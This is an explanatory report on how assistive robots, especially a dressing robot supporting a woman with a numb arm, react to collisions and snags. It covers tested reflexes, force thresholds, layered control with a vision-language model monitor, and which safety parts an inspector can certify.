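One study compared ten reactions on a robot arm that struck a device standing in for a human hand at about 0.23 metres per second. One reaction simply stopped the arm. Another, called "zero-g", had the motors carry only the robot's own weight, so that a person could push the arm away. Others pulled the arm back or let it move off in proportion to the push. The choice of reaction generally makes little difference to the peak force of the first impact, but it affects what happens afterwards. Two of the reactions that yielded to the push made the arm move off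 so fast that it could have hit someone behind it. The stop and zero-g reactions worked best overall, although the stop could still clamp a hand.

The best reaction also depends on what the robot is holding. Letting the robot's arm move freely could spill an open container, so the team tested a reaction that lets the gripper move but keeps it upright. A dressing robot supporting the woman's arm could not safely use zero-g, because the motors would no longer hold her arm up and it might drop. Pulling the gripper back could also be a mistake, since the sleeve would drag her arm along. Slackening the cloth and then opening the gripper might be safer, once her arm has other support.

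Vorndamme and colleagues include a state called "no safe reflex". If a collision is possible and no tested reaction would be safe, the robot halts before contact and waits for the person to move or for a new plan. Similarly, a dressing robot could wait to raise an arm until it has a safe way to lower it.

### Layered systems in tests

Rafiq and colleagues built a dressing robot that uses both force limits and what the person tells it. It carries on at forces up to 15 newtons, records a possible snag between 15 and 35, and pauses above 35. It then lets the person move the arm and asks through a text chatbot whether she can free the garment. It can also try to free the garment itself by moving back and changing its path. If the person reports pain, it offers to slow down or stop.

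They set these thresholds after an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people imitating the stiff postures of stroke patients. They then caused snags on purpose.

| Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person helps | 12 | 25 of 31 serious snags freed, and 6 trials ended early |
| Robot frees the garment | 9 | 20 of 23 serious snags freed, and 3 timed out |
| Person reports pain | 3 | 1 dressing completed and 2 ended early |
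| No limits or questions | 3 | Forces reached 40 to 60 newtons before the person pressed the emergency stop |

In one recorded snag, the robot paused about 5 milliseconds after the force passed 35 newtons, but it took another 0.4 seconds to let the arm move freely. The person needed about five seconds more to free the cloth and confirm they had done so.

The layers clearly reduced the force compared with having none. But the participants were two healthy members of the research group, who could feel the pull and type a reply. The woman with the numb arm might not be able to do either. At 5 newtons, this robot would classify her situation as normal and keep pulling, and none of its layers estimates the strain in her shoulder. The robot responds to pain by pulling more slowly, which would also do little to protect her, because a slower pull can stretch a tendon just as far. Rafiq and colleagues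 expect to adjust the thresholds for older people and stroke patients and to add speech.

Hao and colleagues also used several layers. Besides the learned penalty for force, their robot used a controller that yields somewhat when someone pushes it, and it ended a trial if the participant asked or the force passed 18 newtons. However, the penalty and the 18-newton stop both relied on a force estimate based on the loads on the robot's joints, so a single bad reading could make both fail.

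Newer designs often divide the layers by speed. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a slow loop in which a vision-language model checks the scene about once a second, and a fast loop that corrects each movement before the motors carry it out. The fast loop can act in time but works only with positions, speeds and forces, so the slow loop interprets rules such as keeping away from someone's sore shoulder.

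For the woman in the cardigan, the fast loop would keep both force and strain below their limits. The slow loop could lower those limits or request a pause, but never raise them. When the strain estimate nears its maximum, the controller stops pulling, slackens the sleeve, lowers her arm and calls the carer. If she says "stop", it does the same without calculating anything. If the vision-language model detects a danger and requests a pause, the controller should respond the same way. The monitor in *HazardArena* made the robot hold still instead, which is reasonable when the robot is about to put a phone on a stove but could be harmful when it is holding up someone's arm.

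### What an inspector can certify

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), another survey, separates physical contact safety from semantic safety. Physical contact safety means keeping force, impulse, speed and the place of contact within numerical limits. Semantic safety concerns what objects and situations mean, such as which parts of a scene the robot must not touch. An inspector can check the numerical limits with a force gauge, but has no comparable instrument for checking that a model will recognise every dangerous situation.

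Reactions after contact fall in between. Vorndamme and colleagues propose that designers list the collisions that could occur in a task, measure each reaction in the worst cases, and let the robot use only the reactions that stay within the limits. They argue that an inspector could certify reactions chosen this way, because safety standards require experiments, not theory alone. They also say that machine-learned reflexes cannot yet meet the standards, because nobody can guarantee what they will do. Their own method assumes one robot, one person and one unexpected contact at a time, and they set some limits from experience because the injury data did not exist.

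*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes an attempt to bring language models closer to certification. A language model turns written safety requirements into formal rules, which dual-processor hardware then applies predictably. The design follows ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. An inspector could read and test these rules, which is an advantage over querying a model during each movement. The second processor guards against hardware faults but not against a mistaken rule, which both processors would carry out.

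In the dressing robot, the best candidates for certification are the force limit, the stop button and a tested way of releasing the arm. The estimate of shoulder strain is the most important measure for this woman, but an inspector could check only that the controller obeys a given strain limit, not that the tendon model fits her. The pain recogniser, the speech recogniser and the vision-language model would remain uncertified aids. The robot can still use them if its certified parts do not depend on them and they cannot loosen a limit.
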